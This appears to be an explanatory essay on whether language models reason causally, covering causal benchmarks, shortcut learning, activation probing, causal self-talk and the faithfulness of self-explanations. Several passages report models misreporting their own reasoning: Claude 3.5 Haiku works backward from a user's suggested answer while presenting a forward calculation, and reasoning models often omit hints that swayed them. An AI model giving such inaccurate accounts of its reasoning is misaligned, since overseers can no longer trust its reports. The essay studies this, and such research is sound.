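*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test in which a model must decide whether a causal claim follows from statements about correlation and independence alone. In one possible item, using the garden's letters, L, B and R are all correlated, but B and R are independent once L is known. The claim "L directly causes B" doesn't follow, because the chain B → L → R fits equally well. If R and S are independent but both correlate with W, the claim "R directly causes W" does follow, assuming there are no hidden causes.

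The seventeen models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 did little better than guessing, but later models with built-in reasoning did much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports F1 scores of 20 for random answers, 29 for GPT-4 and 66 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Splitting the task into four prompts raised o3-mini's score to 84. The model had to find which variables are linked, find where arrows meet, work out any other directions that follow, and then check the claim. These are the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm, so o3-mini could carry out the procedure when someone described it.

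### High scores and shortcuts

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions. They also tested models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Guessing gives about 50% on both:

| System | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 81.4% | 51.9% |
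| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answering directly | 84.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Simple classifier using surface features | 86.8% | 79.1% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on CLadder's nonsense stories and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, so it can't have got those answers from familiar facts about smoking.

Models that answer without reasoning rely more on familiar words. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced names such as "smoking" with placeholders such as "X₁" and required an immediate answer. On CLadder's questions about interventions, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points in five small models and 6.7 in nine larger ones. The drop was largest for familiar subjects such as vaccines and almost absent in stories that already used nonsense words. Accuracy fell more on two other benchmarks,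 but there Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in everyday questions, which removes information anyone would need to answer them.

Clarke and colleagues doubt that even the high scores reflect causal reasoning, because CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. A model can answer most questions about a treatment's average effect by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the garden example, this rule would wrongly imply that pushing the needle down brings rain. The classifier in the table used only features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain phrases.

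The researchers suspect that recent models learned such shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. When they deleted the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, the scores of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But a model that reasons well could also answer some of these questions correctly by assuming a plausible graph and guessing, for example, that smoking raises the risk of cancer. In one type of CLadder question, the wording alone determines the answer.

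More troublingly, small changes to a question could greatly change GPT-5.2's accuracy. It always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time.

The CounterBench scores are difficult to interpret. Clarke and colleagues take them as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar questions. But open models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder questions scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench, and the simple classifier scored even higher. GPT-5.5 did no better than chance, though it should have if it used the same shortcuts. Its score is also surprising because it answered 94% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactual questions correctly. Without examining its individual errors, we can't tell whether its reasoning failed or it interpreted the questions in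 a way that doesn't match the answer key.

Another benchmark, *METER* (2026), tests causal reasoning about a given text. Gemini 3 Pro identified causal relations with 93.5% accuracy, close to the human average of 95.8%. Models did worse on interventions and counterfactuals. Qwen3-Next-Thinking, for example, answered 72.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 91.0% for people.

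### Answering compared with investigating

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer causal questions and whether they could apply causal knowledge to repair a system. In the first task, models could request data and run interventions before answering. In the second, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, had dropped. A model had 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls would help, and then had to recommend a fix. To pass, a model had to achieve at least 90% of the possible improvement with its fix and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

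GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the simulated systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in less than 4%, although it was among the best at answering questions. When each model used its best agent design, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% of the main causal questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 77%. A high score on causal questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will investigate.

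These results also count against the parrot hypothesis. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so a model couldn't learn from text which control would work. GPT-6 Astra must have used evidence from its own experiments in many of the systems it repaired. But when two independent causes each needed fixing, the three leading models found a working fix in at most 6% of cases.

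A model can also find the right action without being able to explain it. Claude Opus 5.5 recommended a working fix in about 37% of systems, but in about half of those, its account of the causes wasn't good enough to pass.

### Looking for a graph behind the answers

A model that gives a wrong answer may still encode the right information. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 CLadder questions whose evidence contradicts common sense. The models' direct answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time, but a linear probe trained on ordinary questions read the right answer from their activations at least 97% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode what the evidence supports but fall back on the familiar answer.

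The probe did almost as well on the smallest model as on the largest, so its success might have a simpler explanation. Ding and Zhang controlled for several features of the wording, but Clarke and colleagues later showed that the numbers in CLadder questions often give away the answer too.

Ding and Zhang then intervened on a seven-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions for pairs of questions with opposite answers. Removing the direction associated with the answer eliminated 96% of the difference between these predictions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting activations along the direction didn't reliably change the model's answers. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching ordinary question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. They made this swap at the end of the network, where the activations almost determine the next word, so it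 may just have copied the other question's answer.

These experiments concern a single yes-or-no answer rather than the separate arrows of a causal graph. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) looks for such arrows in language models' activations as they process stories with a background, a condition and an ending. By common sense, the background should influence both the condition and the ending, and the condition should influence the ending. The paper's algorithm recovered this structure more accurately than an earlier one. But the algorithm compares activations across many stories, so the graph may describe how the parts of the stories vary together even if the model doesn't use such a graph to understand any single story.

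*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses probes to look for a graph that links premises to conclusions. Arrows in such a graph can point from effect to cause, because "the soil is wet" may be a premise for "it rained". *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), which is closer to the causal question, reports that a linear decoder can read information about a system's mechanism from a language model's activations, but becomes unreliable when the delay between cause and effect changes.

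None of these studies matches Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, in which adding one encoded causal arrow in a small transformer changed its answer to a counterfactual question as predicted. The evidence that large language models have causal knowledge still comes mainly from their behaviour.

### How a model says it adds

A model's explanation of its own behaviour has to be true of the model as well as of the world. Lindsey and colleagues, who found the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also showed that a model can describe a correct method that it didn't use. They asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got this, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

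The researchers traced how the model calculated 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The model's explanation correctly shows why the sum is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, whereas training on predictions shaped the circuits that do the adding. That training doesn't automatically give the model a description of those circuits.

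In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned backward, but its written steps didn't show this. It was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine unaided. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. Internally, it had started from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, and worked out that the previous step had to give 0.8. The correct result is 3. Like a planner, the model had found an intermediate step that would lead to a chosen end point, but it presented that step as part of a forward calculation.

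### Making an agent's statements matter

One remedy is to train an agent so that its statements influence what it does. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, begin with five requirements for a method of explanation:

- It should be *grounded*, using terms that people understand.
- It should be *flexible* enough to produce different forms, such as labels or sentences.
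- It should interfere as little as possible with the agent's training and performance.
- It should scale to larger networks.
- It should be *faithful*, meaning that it describes the agent accurately. Ideally, changing the description should change the agent's behaviour to match.

An ordinary decoder, trained like a probe to report an agent's beliefs, can meet the first four requirements. But its reports don't affect the agent, so it can't meet the ideal version of the fifth. Feeding the reports back into the agent as inputs isn't enough, because the agent's memory already contains the same information and the agent can ignore them.

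Causal self-talk solves this by sometimes removing the memory during training. Let m be the agent's memory, x its observation and z its message about its beliefs. The normal update and the altered one are

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

m′ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀)

In the second, the memory returns to its state at the start of the episode, m₀, so the agent has to get what it needs from the message. Roy and colleagues tried three training goals: earning as much reward as possible, reconstructing the lost memory, and acting as the agent would have with its memory intact.

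The researchers tested the method in a simulated building with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Each duck had a tag with a made-up name, such as "gavagai", and the agent had to fetch the duck with a given name. The tags usually stayed the same between rounds, so remembering them helped, but sometimes the ducks swapped tags. In its messages, the agent reported which tag it believed was in which room, and the researchers used the true locations to train these messages.

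In normal runs, agents with ordinary decoders were about as likely as agents with causal self-talk to go to the room named in their message. The researchers also inserted messages naming a random room. Agents with ordinary decoders couldn't respond to these, and agents that merely received their messages as inputs followed them only slightly more often than chance. Agents with causal self-talk followed them much more often, especially after training to maximise reward. Inserting true locations also helped these agents earn more reward. Causal self-talk worked less well with sentences than with simple labels, and the version that reconstructed memory mostly failed with them.

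These tests show that a message can control the agent, but the researchers had to reset its memory whenever they inserted a message. In a normal run, the agent has both its memory and the message, so the memory may still determine most of what it does. The messages also described only where the ducks were. Roy and colleagues note that a full answer to "why did you do that?" might also need to include the agent's goals, plans and model of the world.

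### Testing self-explanations

A language model that reasons in writing also receives its own statements as inputs, and they too may leave out what determined its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

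Checking whether an explanation resembles what happens inside the model is a poor substitute for an intervention. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares correlational measures of whether written reasoning is faithful with a causal measure based on interventions. Across five models and three sets of questions, the average rank correlations between the two kinds of measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.22. An explanation can therefore score well on a correlational measure even if the concepts it mentions had little influence on the answer.

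Some self-reports depend on the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. The model evidently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word.

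Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ruled out explanations based on common knowledge in another way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices, such as between two flats, using random weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The model couldn't have guessed these weights from what people usually want, and its training examples contained only choices, but it could still report the weights with some accuracy. Further training in reporting such weights made it more accurate, including about preferences that this training hadn't covered. The model might still have worked out the weights by imagining choices and noticing which it would make, rather than by observing the process that produces its choices.

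For ordinary decisions, it is harder to rule out common knowledge as the source of a model's explanation. Suppose a language model controls the garden's sprinkler, turns it on despite a low barometer reading, and explains that somebody had pushed the needle down. The explanation is evidence that the model knows a forced reading is not a sign of rain, and it could use that knowledge to act well. But it could give the same explanation if a timer had turned the sprinkler on. To test whether the knowledge produced this decision, a researcher could first remove the mention of the push and check that the model now leaves the sprinkler off. The researcher could then restore the mention but edit the model's activations so that they represent an untouched needle. If the explanation is true, the model should again leave the sprinkler off.
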